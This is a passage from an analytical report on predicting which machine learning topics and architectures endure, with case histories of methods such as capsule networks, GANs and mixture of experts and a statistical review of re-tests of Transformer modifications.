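The software returned only six to nine themes per period, so a theme could go missing without fading. Belfiore and colleagues think that this happened to data mining. The share of motor themes that kept their status for one period was therefore between 58 percent, if all the missing themes faded, and 83 percent, if they all kept it. For two periods, the range is 20 to 80 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

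Even these figures are probably too high for new topics in general, because the eight themes are ones that appeared in at least three periods in a row. The search also favored some themes, because it included only papers whose title or abstract contained "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science". Two of the eight themes were themselves search terms, including the only one of the five early leaders that was on top at the end.

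### Predicting which topics will grow

A topic's popularity in five years is easy to predict because large topics mostly stay large. In Ofer and Linial's data, a simple model using only a topic's current popularity explained 97 percent of the variation in popularity five years later. The same approach explained almost none of the variation in how much each topic grew or shrank, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Their best model used each topic's history, related patents, the number of review articles and the topic's name, and explained 45 percent of the variation in growth.

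One of the more useful signs was the ratio of reviews to original research, which was higher for declining topics, perhaps because people write reviews once a field has matured. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds in machine learning, where topics move faster and much of the work appears at conferences that PubMed doesn't cover.

Real forecasts would probably do worse than 45 percent. Ofer and Linial chose topics they knew of when they did the study, which they acknowledge leaves out topics that had disappeared. The language model that processed the topic names had also learned from text written as late as 2018, so it may have picked up hints about how some topics turned out.

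Predicting only the direction of change is easier. For terms that are already rising fast in computer science abstracts, a classifier can correctly predict about 80 percent of the time whether they will be more or less common three years later, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But methods that extrapolate from mentions of a term can't predict a technique that has no name yet, such as the Transformer before 2017.

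### The cost of staying with an old topic

Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied what happened to researchers who kept to their old subjects as deep learning took over. They identified 5,359 people who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and tracked their papers there until 2022. They counted 2013 as the first year of the deep learning era because AlexNet appeared at the end of 2012.

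To measure persistence, they scored from 0 to 100 how similar the text of each person's papers in a given year was to the text of that person's earlier papers. Comparing a short text with a long one tends to lower the similarity, so they drew samples of equal size 1,000 times and averaged the scores. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations among papers from the same conference and year. Their regression allowed for lasting differences between people and for each person's previous results and co-authors.

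Before 2013, persistence had no clear relation to impact. Afterward, each additional 10 points of persistence went with about 1.8 percentile points less impact. Persistent researchers did publish more, with roughly 0.3 extra papers a year for each additional 10 points. Impact rose most for people whose new work overlapped with their old work by 25 to 50 percent, so a partial change of direction seems to have raised impact more than a complete one.

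This penalty is modest, and the full model explained only about 3 percent of the variation in impact. The true penalty may be larger, because only about half of the 5,359 researchers had enough papers to enter the regression, and anyone whose work the two conferences stopped accepting would drop out of the later data. But citations partly follow fashion, as Bao and Li acknowledge, so a fall in citations doesn't necessarily mean the work got worse.

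The study also looks at a trend that we now know lasted. Researchers in 2013 did not know it would, and others have moved into topics that soon faded. The study has no data on those researchers, so its results can't show whether people who follow new trends benefit on average.

### Does hype follow a cycle?

The research firm Gartner's hype cycle is the best-known model of how technologies gain and lose favor. In this model, expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", recover as people learn what it is good for, and level off as it becomes mainstream. Gartner has been placing technologies on this curve for decades, so others can look up what became of them.

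*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), by the investor Michael Mullany, examined more than 200 technologies. According to a summary on TechRecipe, only a few, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, developed roughly as the hype cycle model implies. The Economist's *Free exchange* column later extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Many others become widely used without a crash. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If both figures refer to the same set of technologies, about half of them reached the trough, since the 40 percent that recovered would then make up a fifth of the total.

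*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites some contrary evidence from a study of 151 emerging technologies, which found that most passed through all five stages before winning wide acceptance. The results may differ because the studies used different methods to select technologies and judge their progress. For example, a sample of technologies that succeeded would contain no permanent failures.

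The Economist's estimate, the closest figure here to a survival rate, suggests that a technology in the trough has about a 40 percent chance of recovery. But the estimate covers all kinds of technology, and it depends on which ones Gartner chooses to list and where it places them. A technology can also disappear from the list without having failed. Gartner (2024) dropped "operational AI systems" from its AI hype cycle because another entry, "AI engineering", had absorbed it.

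Gartner (2024) judged in August of that year that generative AI was past the "peak of inflated expectations" on its hype cycle. Papers about large language models were growing quickly at the time, but this doesn't show that Gartner was wrong, because research and use can both grow while expectations fall. The hype cycle's vertical axis has no unit, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against such a judgment.

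## Histories of six methods that lasted, faded or returned

Counts of papers show when interest in a method rose or fell, but not what anyone could have predicted at the time. Case histories are better suited to that. The six methods here are capsule networks, generative adversarial networks, LSTMs, the Transformer, state-space models and mixture of experts. For each, we ask what a careful observer could have known two years after publication about whether other groups had reproduced the results, the method worked at larger scale, people used it outside its original task, and it suited the available hardware. We chose these well-known methods because they turned out differently, so their histories can suggest which signals to look for but can't give a rate of survival.

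### Capsule networks and the hardware lottery

Convolutional networks are good at detecting the parts of an object but have trouble with new viewpoints. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, proposed capsules as an alternative. A capsule is a small group of artificial neurons whose output is a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

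Each capsule multiplies its vector by learned matrices to predict the vectors of the larger objects it might belong to. At first, the network connects it equally to all of them. The network then combines the predictions for each larger object and takes the dot product of the result with each individual prediction. A large dot product means the two agree, so the network strengthens that connection and weakens the capsule's others. It repeats this process, called routing, about three times for every image.

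Early results on simple images were good. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the rates were 5.2 and 8.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, seven capsule networks working together got 10.6 percent wrong. Sabour and colleagues said this was about what convolutional networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on that data. They thought capsules probably needed "a lot more small insights" to beat a mature technology.

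Those insights didn't come. Two years later, *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) found that five routing methods often did worse than setting the connection strengths equally or at random. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reported that the best capsule design had reached only 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, while the best convolutional networks and Transformers had reached about 90 percent.

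One possible explanation is bad luck with hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were slow at the matrix multiplications the networks required. Progress had to wait for graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation. In 2012, a Google system used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

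Hooker suggests that capsules may be a later case of an idea losing out because it didn't suit the available hardware. Their routing runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips. She takes the example from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), which argues that chips and software tuned for established operations make new ideas harder to explore.

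Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 capsule designs on small images, where speed was not the main obstacle. The routing was supposed to adapt to each image, but in most layers it hardly changed. Many capsules also stopped responding to any image because they received too weak a training signal. In one design, only about 6 of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were still active after training. The central mechanism wasn't working as intended even at a small scale, so faster chips alone would probably not have kept capsule networks from fading.

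Capsule networks still have a few specialized uses. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses them to recognize fruit, and *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (2026) got its best overall accuracy from them on tasks with very few training examples. The second paper still describes capsules as in the early stages of development, more than eight years after the 2017 paper.

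### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Both are trained on the same quantity:

average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The discriminator adjusts its parameters to increase this quantity by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator adjusts its parameters to decrease it by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. As *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) points out, a discriminator that can separate the two sets completely may give the generator no useful signal.

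Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. By 2016, other groups had reproduced the results, built better versions and started generating images from text descriptions. GANs also ran well on GPUs and produced an image in a single pass. Their known problems were unstable training and a tendency to produce too narrow a range of images. Many papers offered fixes, but *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that any of the variants it tested consistently beat the original, and most reached similar scores with enough tuning. An observer could have concluded that GANs were improving more slowly than it seemed, but could not have predicted from this which rival would overtake them.

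The rival was the diffusion model, first proposed in 2015. To train one, engineers add random noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. In 2017, diffusion would have looked like a minor idea. Even in 2020, when *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, set a record on CIFAR-10, the quality of its samples on one set of larger images was only similar to that of a GAN from 2017.

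Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected that GANs were ahead partly because researchers had spent years refining their designs. They gave diffusion models similar attention and added a way to trade variety for image quality, as GANs could. The resulting models beat the best GANs on ImageNet. A forecast in mid-2016 that GANs would continue to lead image generation would have held for nearly five years, but GANs did not regain the lead in the five years after that.

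The same argument about neglect now applies to GANs. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues noted that a popular GAN design still resembled one from 2015, while other image models had adopted newer components. They built a simpler GAN with modern parts and a more stable training objective. It scored 2.75 on a standard set of faces, compared with 3.78 for the popular design. The score measures statistical distance from real images, so lower is better. The new GAN also compared well with diffusion models. They didn't test generating images from text, so their results don't show that GANs could replace today's commercial systems.

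GAN training is also still used in diffusion systems. Diffusion is slow because it takes many steps, so engineers often use distillation, which means training a faster model to do the same job in one or two. GAN training objectives are widely used for this, according to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026). In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used a GAN objective alone to turn large text-to-image models into one-step generators. These scored better than the original multi-step models, and training took about a ninth of the GPU time that a leading alternative needed to reach its best score. But the one-step generator starts with the parameters of a trained diffusion model, so GAN training has been absorbed into diffusion rather than returning as a separate method.

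### LSTMs

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory after each. In early versions, the training signal faded as it passed back through many steps, so the network couldn't learn connections between distant items. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory) in 1997 to solve this. In its usual form, each memory cell follows the rule

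new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

where f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its latest input and its previous output. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the memory passes through almost unchanged, and so does the training signal. The 1997 version had no f. Schmidhuber's group added it two years later.

In 1999, there was little reason to expect the LSTM to succeed. Most of the evidence for it came from artificial tests of long memory, few groups besides its inventors had used it, and computers were too slow for large models. But by 2016, Google was using LSTMs for speech recognition and translation.

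The Transformer then displaced LSTMs in language. An LSTM has to process a text one word at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle during training. *EMTSF* (2025), which combines several models to forecast time series, attributes the decline of LSTMs to slow and unstable training. The gain from switching to Transformers depended on scale.

LSTMs are still common in time-series work, such as forecasting sales or electricity demand. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies TiRex as the only recurrent model among the large pretrained forecasting models. TiRex uses part of xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM that Hochreiter and others published in 2024. *TiRex-2* (2026) extends TiRex to several variables at once.

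The evidence for xLSTM in language is surprisingly good. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a lower training error than Transformers for the same compute, and the advantage grows as the text gets longer. If these results hold up, xLSTM should appeal to companies that train large models, but it hasn't yet appeared in the leading open ones. Hochreiter helped develop both xLSTM and TiRex, so more independent tests would be useful.

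### The Transformer

In a Transformer, the network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of the token itself and every earlier one. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. This operation is called attention. In training, the network can process all the tokens at once, which suits GPUs, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of dot products.

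"Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, claimed that attention could replace recurrence entirely. Most of its evidence came from translation, where its larger model beat earlier systems after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. By 2019, the evidence was much broader and all four signals were positive. Several groups had trained Transformers as general language models, and OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the larger translation model.

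Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compiled 59 records of published language model designs, 58 of which gave enough detail to classify. The share of hybrids, which combine different kinds of attention or memory, has risen quickly:

| Period | Classified records | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 |
| 2026, to September 22 | 27 | 17 |

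Tan and colleagues chose the models by hand and did not weight them by use, so these figures are not market shares. Some of the hybrids use only attention, which covers the whole text in some layers and just nearby tokens in others.

In a separate examination of 11 of the best models with downloadable weights, all 11 could still look up individual earlier tokens, but only one, K2-Horizon, used full attention in every layer. Even K2-Horizon slightly changes the original design by letting several queries share the same keys and values. A 2019 forecast that leading models would still use attention in 2026 would have been right for all 11, but a forecast that every layer would still compare each token with all the earlier ones would have been wrong for 10.

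### State-space models and hybrids

A state-space model, like an LSTM, reads a text while updating a memory of fixed size. Its basic form is

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

where A, B and C are matrices. In early versions, these stayed the same for every token. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, from December 2023, adjusts the update according to the input, so it can keep some information and discard the rest. The cost of processing a text grows in proportion to its length, but the model can't go back and look up an exact earlier token.

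Gu and Dao tested Mamba on language with models of up to about 3 billion parameters, and claimed that it matched Transformers about twice its size. They also tested it on audio and DNA. Mamba needed custom GPU code to run fast. In 2024, Mamba-2 restricted the state update so that GPUs could do more of the work as matrix multiplication. Mamba's developers managed to adapt their method to the hardware, unlike those of capsule networks.

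The fixed-size memory remained a weakness. Tan and colleagues describe earlier tests in which models with similar overall language performance differed greatly in how well they recalled specific associations. The usual solution was to put some attention back. Jamba, a hybrid from 2024, has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. *CLASP* (2026), which studies attacks on such models, describes hybrids as matching or beating pure Transformers on standard benchmarks while using much less computation. Hybrids used to be weak at deep reasoning, but the recent Nemotron-3 hybrids have achieved leading results on multi-step reasoning tasks.

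Two years after Mamba appeared, an observer could have seen that the idea worked at scale, although mostly in combination with attention. That still seems right. Five of the 11 leading models in Tan and colleagues' comparison use layers with a fixed-size memory, with about three such layers for every attention layer. None of the five uses Mamba itself. Their layers come from linear attention, a related line of research, so a forecast about fixed-size memory would have been more accurate than one about Mamba.

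Companies have also moved away from hybrids. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, began with a hybrid that included linear attention, went back to full attention, and then adopted a design in which most layers attend only to selected tokens. Hybrids have been growing for only two or three years, which is a short record.

### What response times show about attention

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their model designs, so outsiders have to look for indirect evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four of their models took to begin a reply. The prompts contained about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens of text from old books, followed by an instruction to answer "OK". Reasoning was switched off, and the order of the lengths was random, so that busy periods would not distort the comparison. Epoch AI then fitted the curve

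seconds = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length in millions of tokens. Full attention should contribute to γ, because its cost grows with the square of the length.

| Model | β | γ | 95% range for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

(The ranges come from a slightly different fit, which also limits the influence of unusually slow replies.)

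The two GPT models clearly have a quadratic component, and Sonnet 5 is close to linear. The best fit for Opus 5 is also nearly linear, but its timings were so noisy that the range includes both zero and the value for Terra. The result for Claude therefore depends mainly on Sonnet 5.

Quadratic growth doesn't necessarily make a model slow at the lengths people can use today. At 850,000 tokens, the fitted curves give about 11 seconds for both Terra and Sonnet. The quadratic term accounts for about half of Terra's time but less than a tenth of Sonnet's even at the top of the range. The difference would matter much more at 10 million tokens, but Epoch AI has no measurements beyond about 1 million.

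These results suggest that Sonnet 5 relies much less on full attention than the GPT models do. Anthropic could instead be using linear attention, attention to selected tokens, attention to nearby tokens or some mixture, and the results can't show which. In principle, Anthropic could also flatten the curve by assigning more chips to longer prompts. A quadratic curve doesn't prove that a model uses full attention in every layer, because a hybrid that uses it in one layer out of four would also have a quadratic curve, with about a quarter of the curvature.

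Epoch AI later tested newer OpenAI models and found that GPT-6 Astra was still clearly quadratic. But γ fell from 11.7 in GPT-6 Sol to 4.8 in GPT-6.1 Sol, a drop of 59 percent. The fitted times imply that β rose by about a fifth, so faster chips alone would not explain the change. OpenAI may have started to replace some of its full attention too, but timing data can't confirm this. On the evidence so far, plain attention is becoming less common in open models and probably at Anthropic, but every leading model whose design is public still uses some form of attention.

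### Mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight to give each one. The output is

g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

where E₁(x) is the first expert's output for the input x and g₁ is its weight. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues proposed the method in 1991 as a way to divide a problem into simpler parts, and tested it on telling vowel sounds apart. The modern version sets all but a few of the weights to zero and doesn't run the experts concerned, which is why a model's active parameters can be so few compared with its total.

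In 1993 there was little sign that running only part of a network would be useful, because networks were so small that running all of one took little compute. Google researchers revived the method in 2017 with models of up to 137 billion parameters. Two years later it was still unusual outside Google, because it was complicated and training was often unstable. It also suited GPUs poorly. They work best on large, uniform batches, and routing inputs to different parts of the network divides a batch into uneven pieces that may have to travel between chips.

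Engineers found ways around these problems, and mixture of experts is now standard. Ten of the 11 leading models in Tan and colleagues' comparison use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or less than 4 percent. Like capsule networks, mixture of experts depends on routing, but each expert is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best. The amount of compute the method could save also grew with model size, which gave companies a strong reason to solve the remaining problems.

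### What an observer could have known after two years

The table gives a rough judgment of each method two years after it first appeared. "Untried" means hardly anyone had the resources to run the test.

| Method | Year judged | Reproduced by others | Larger scale | Other tasks | Hardware fit | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | 2019 | Partly | Failed | Small ones | Poor | Rare |
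| GANs | 2016 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good | Absorbed |
| LSTMs | 1999 | Little | Untried | Little | Poor | Specialized |
| Transformer | 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good | Standard, modified |
| Mamba | 2025 | Yes | Yes, mostly in hybrids | Yes | Good, after changes | Part of hybrids |
| Mixture of experts | 1993 | Little | Untried | Little | Poor | Standard |

Each signal has at least one case against it:

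- **Reproduction by others.** Many groups reproduced GANs, and diffusion models displaced them anyway. Few had tried mixture of experts by 1993.
- **Results at larger scale.** Published tests of xLSTM show it scaling better than Transformers, but the leading open models don't use it.
- **Use on other tasks.** Researchers applied capsule networks to many small problems without making them competitive on large ones.
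- **Hardware fit.** Mixture of experts suited GPUs poorly and became standard. GANs suited them well and lost to a method that needed many more steps per image.

A failed test seems to be stronger evidence against a method than the lack of a test. By 2019, researchers had the data and the chips to try capsule networks on harder images, and the results were poor. Nobody could have run a comparable test of LSTMs in 1999 or of mixture of experts in 1993, so the lack of large-scale results was weak evidence against either. This distinction fits all three cases, but it is easy to find a rule that fits three known outcomes.

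The time a method takes to catch on also depends on the starting date. Mixture of experts took about thirty years to become common if counted from 1991, but less than ten if counted from its 2017 revival. A two-year test would have missed it from either date, and would have missed diffusion models too. The signals are therefore more useful for judging whether a currently successful method will last than for ruling out an obscure one.

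A method's fit with hardware is harder to interpret now than in 2012, because chip designers increasingly build for methods that are already successful. Hooker notes that a new chip makes economic sense only if its intended use will last more than three years, which favors established methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could entrench Transformers at the expense of alternatives such as diffusion models for text. A good fit with current chips may therefore help a method last, but it is weaker evidence of the method's merits because it is partly a result of past success.

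## Claimed improvements re-tested under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a new method nearly always report that it beats older ones. But the inventors choose the test, tune their own method carefully, and often copy the older methods' scores from earlier papers. In a controlled re-test, researchers run the old and new methods with the same code, data and compute. One re-test can cover dozens of claims, including forgotten ones, so re-tests give a better estimate of how often claims hold up than case histories do. In most re-tests, only a small share of the claimed gains held up.

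### Forty changes to the Transformer

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in a single Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021).

The baseline was a nearly standard Transformer with 223 million parameters. Most variants had about the same number of parameters as the baseline or needed about the same number of operations. The team pretrained each one on 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German. With a few exceptions, they used the same hyperparameters throughout (settings chosen before training, such as how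 large each adjustment to the parameters should be). To measure chance variation, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each variant.

One of the main measures was pretraining loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. The baseline finished with a loss of 1.838. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 did better, but only eight beat the baseline by more than 0.02, which is about four times the chance variation in the baseline's early runs. Five of those eight were versions of the gated linear unit, in which a layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input. The other three, including two mixtures of experts, had about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

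Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the helpful changes were minor, added parameters or slowed the model down, or originally came from Google researchers working in the same codebase. The last group suggests that some gains depend on code details that papers don't describe.

The team considered several other explanations for the poor results. Their codebase was unlikely to be the problem, because one of the Transformer's inventors had built its Transformer code and other researchers had used it to get leading results. The tasks covered most common uses of Transformers. The team could have made mistakes in rebuilding the methods, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

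Poor tuning is harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the original configuration. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, while the baseline had 2.182 at the same stage. They accepted that tuning each method might improve its results, but argued that a really useful change shouldn't need much tuning. They also thought that if poor settings were the main problem, at least some methods would have happened to suit the shared settings, but very few did well. Still, tuning closed more than half of the gap in the only case they tried.

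Later developments suggest that the re-test was a good guide to which changes would last. Open language models now usually include gated linear units and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside the network. Both did well in the test. Mixture of experts has become standard in the largest models. But some Synthesizer variants, which replace or supplement the usual attention weights, also did slightly better than the baseline and never became standard.

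### The 2026 update

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with larger models and mostly newer changes. They tested 19 changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). The paper's total of 20 includes the unmodified baseline. Most of the changes alter attention. Others alter the feed-forward layers, the normalization (rescaling) steps, or the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

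Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens of English text, with the same hyperparameters. Compute per training step differed by no more than 0.13 percent. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 standard tests of skills such as common sense, answering science questions and reading comprehension.

Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs of the same design end with slightly different scores. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. The average is 48.29 and the standard deviation is 0.21 percentage points. They used this standard deviation as the noise floor, the amount of variation to expect from chance alone. They then computed

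z = (method's score − 48.29) / 0.21

for each change, and counted a difference as nominally significant if z was above 2 or below −2. The table shows the differences from the baseline in percentage points.

| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Changes |
|---|---|
| Better (6) | Softpick +0.9, HybridNorm +0.7, QK-Norm +0.5, Sandwich Norm +0.5, ReLU² +0.5, Selective Attention +0.4 |
| Indistinguishable (7) | QK-Norm with GeGLU, Gated Attention with QK-Norm, Softmax-Cap, Selective Attention with QK-Norm, Value-Residual, GeGLU, DenseFormer |
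| Worse (6) | Differential attention −0.5, LayerScale −0.9, HyperConnections −2.0, AttnRes −6.1, SSMax −6.2, Sigmoid Attention −16.1 |

Some of the six gains found in the 19 tests could be luck. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 19 independent tests have a 62 percent chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. After the correction, only two gains, Softpick (0.00015) and HybridNorm (0.027), stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five of the six harmful changes also stayed below it.

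Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the changes in a larger model, with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers instead of 24. Training with HybridNorm failed on all three random seeds they tried, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They blame HybridNorm's rescaling of numbers after each feed-forward layer instead of before it, which is known to make deep networks unstable. Training also failed with SSMax and HyperConnections. Softpick trained normally and stayed ahead of the baseline, making it the only one of the 19 changes to pass both tests.

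### How secure is the one success?

Softpick is a small change to attention. A Transformer normally gives every earlier token at least a little weight. In the version Zhao and colleagues tested, the model subtracts an equal share, 1/n for n tokens, from each weight and sets negative results to zero, so most tokens get no weight.

The corrected p-value of 0.00015 is calculated as if the noise floor of 0.21 points were exact, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times, getting 49.22, 49.05 and 49.31 percent, and compared the two sets of runs with Welch's t-test, which allows for this uncertainty and gave a p-value of 0.0053. They argue that this result doesn't depend on how many methods they tested, because it concerns only one. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest of the more radical attention changes,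 so the number of candidates still matters. Multiplying the p-value by 19 to correct for this gives 0.10, which is no longer statistically significant.

The gain is probably real, but its statistical significance depends on how one estimates the noise. All three Softpick runs beat all three baseline runs. The team also trained QK-Norm three times, and if we assume that chance variation is the same for all three designs and combine their runs to estimate it, Softpick's corrected p-value falls to about 0.01.

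The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker because the team trained it only once at the smaller size. Its p-value is about 0.11 even before correction when the calculation includes the uncertainty in both the baseline's average and the noise floor. By the same calculation, Sigmoid Attention, SSMax and AttnRes are still clearly worse than the baseline after correction. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that some changes do serious harm than that any particular change helps.

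The noise floor may also be too low. The paper contradicts itself about whether the three repeated runs used the training data in a different order. If the order was the same, the runs leave out one source of chance variation.

The results from the larger model, however, are more favorable than the paper's title suggests. Seven promising changes completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had been indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size. If chance variation is similar at both sizes, most of these changes do help the larger model. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven changes look good. One or two more baseline runs would have largely settled this.

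### Why Sigmoid Attention failed with almost the same loss

Sigmoid Attention had by far the worst accuracy, yet its loss was only 2.3 percent higher than the baseline's. Zhao and colleagues reported both measures for six designs:

| Design | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
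| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

The weights in ordinary attention add up to 1, so tokens compete for them, and the network can give almost all the weight to one token when it needs to look up a particular word. Sigmoid Attention scores each token separately, without this competition. The tested version also divided each score by the number of tokens, so in a text of 1,024 tokens, no token could have a weight above about 0.1 percent. This limit probably made it harder to single out one word, although other parts of the network can amplify a weak signal. A version with different scaling might do better.

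The damage was greatest on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage from the story so far. The baseline got 42 percent right and Sigmoid Attention almost none. Loss barely reflects this kind of failure because it averages over every token in ordinary text, and a model can predict most of them from the last few words or from general knowledge. The increase in loss means the typical probability given to the correct token fell by only about 6 percent.

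Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. According to the paper, accuracy on each of the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points. Those drops and the one on LAMBADA would lower the average by at most 11 points, not the reported 16. The SSMax figures are similarly inconsistent. But even an 11-point drop would be the largest in the study, so the conclusion about Sigmoid Attention doesn't depend on which figure is right.

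Loss is still informative. Training the same baseline on different chips changed its loss by 0.015. Sigmoid Attention's loss was 0.058 higher than the baseline's, well outside that variation, while QK-Norm's was only 0.012 lower. Ranking by loss would have put Sigmoid Attention clearly behind, but it would have greatly understated the harm. AttnRes had a much higher loss than Sigmoid Attention but a much smaller drop in accuracy. In the 2021 study, Narang and colleagues found that loss predicted the ranking of designs well on language understanding, with a correlation of 0.87, and less well on question answering, at 0.69.

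### Changes that may need a different recipe

Zhao and colleagues chose not to tune each method. Tuning some methods more than others is one of the main causes of false claims, and a company that wants to improve an existing model would prefer a change that works without further tuning. But engineers have spent years refining the usual settings for models like the baseline, which gives the baseline an advantage over any change that works best with different settings.

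LayerScale is a likely example. It multiplies the output of each layer by a learned number that starts at 0.0001, so each layer contributes almost nothing at first. Its inventors adjusted their other settings to suit the small starting value. With the standard settings, 23 billion training tokens may have been too few for it to catch up.

In other cases, the test differed from the original claim. Zhao and colleagues used a simplified version of HyperConnections that omits some of the mixing between layers. The developers of the Kimi models, who proposed AttnRes, reported gains in a much larger mixture-of-experts model, while the Tencent team tested it in a small model without experts. Softmax-Cap limits extreme values that almost never occur in texts of 1,024 tokens, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. GeGLU, one of the gated linear units that did well in 2021, showed no gain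 because the new baseline already used a similar unit, SwiGLU.

GeGLU also illustrates a general problem with measuring success rates this way. Once a change proves useful, developers build it into the standard design, so it is no longer counted as a new claim in later re-tests. The 2026 baseline contains several past successes, so the test covered only changes not yet in it.

Leading developers use some of the changes that didn't pass. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both include QK-Norm, whose improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction. Developers adopt it largely because it makes training more stable, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a comparison of accuracy between completed runs. Zhao and colleagues give further examples of commercial use, but these aren't entirely reliable. For instance, they describe Llama 3 as using SwiGLU in one place and GeGLU in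 another.

The team chose the changes to cover different parts of the Transformer rather than sampling them at random, and required each to have a published test with at least 500 million parameters, which ruled out many weaker claims. Four of the 19 entries include QK-Norm, so the list contains fewer than 19 separate ideas. Training was short, at about 19 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and fewer than 8 for the larger one, while companies often train models of this size on trillions of tokens. The result is good evidence that adding one of these changes to a standard small model without adjusting anything else usually brings little benefit, but much weaker evidence about what a company could achieve by tuning the same change for a large model.

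### Re-tests in other fields

Similar studies in other areas of machine learning go back many years, and most reached similar conclusions.

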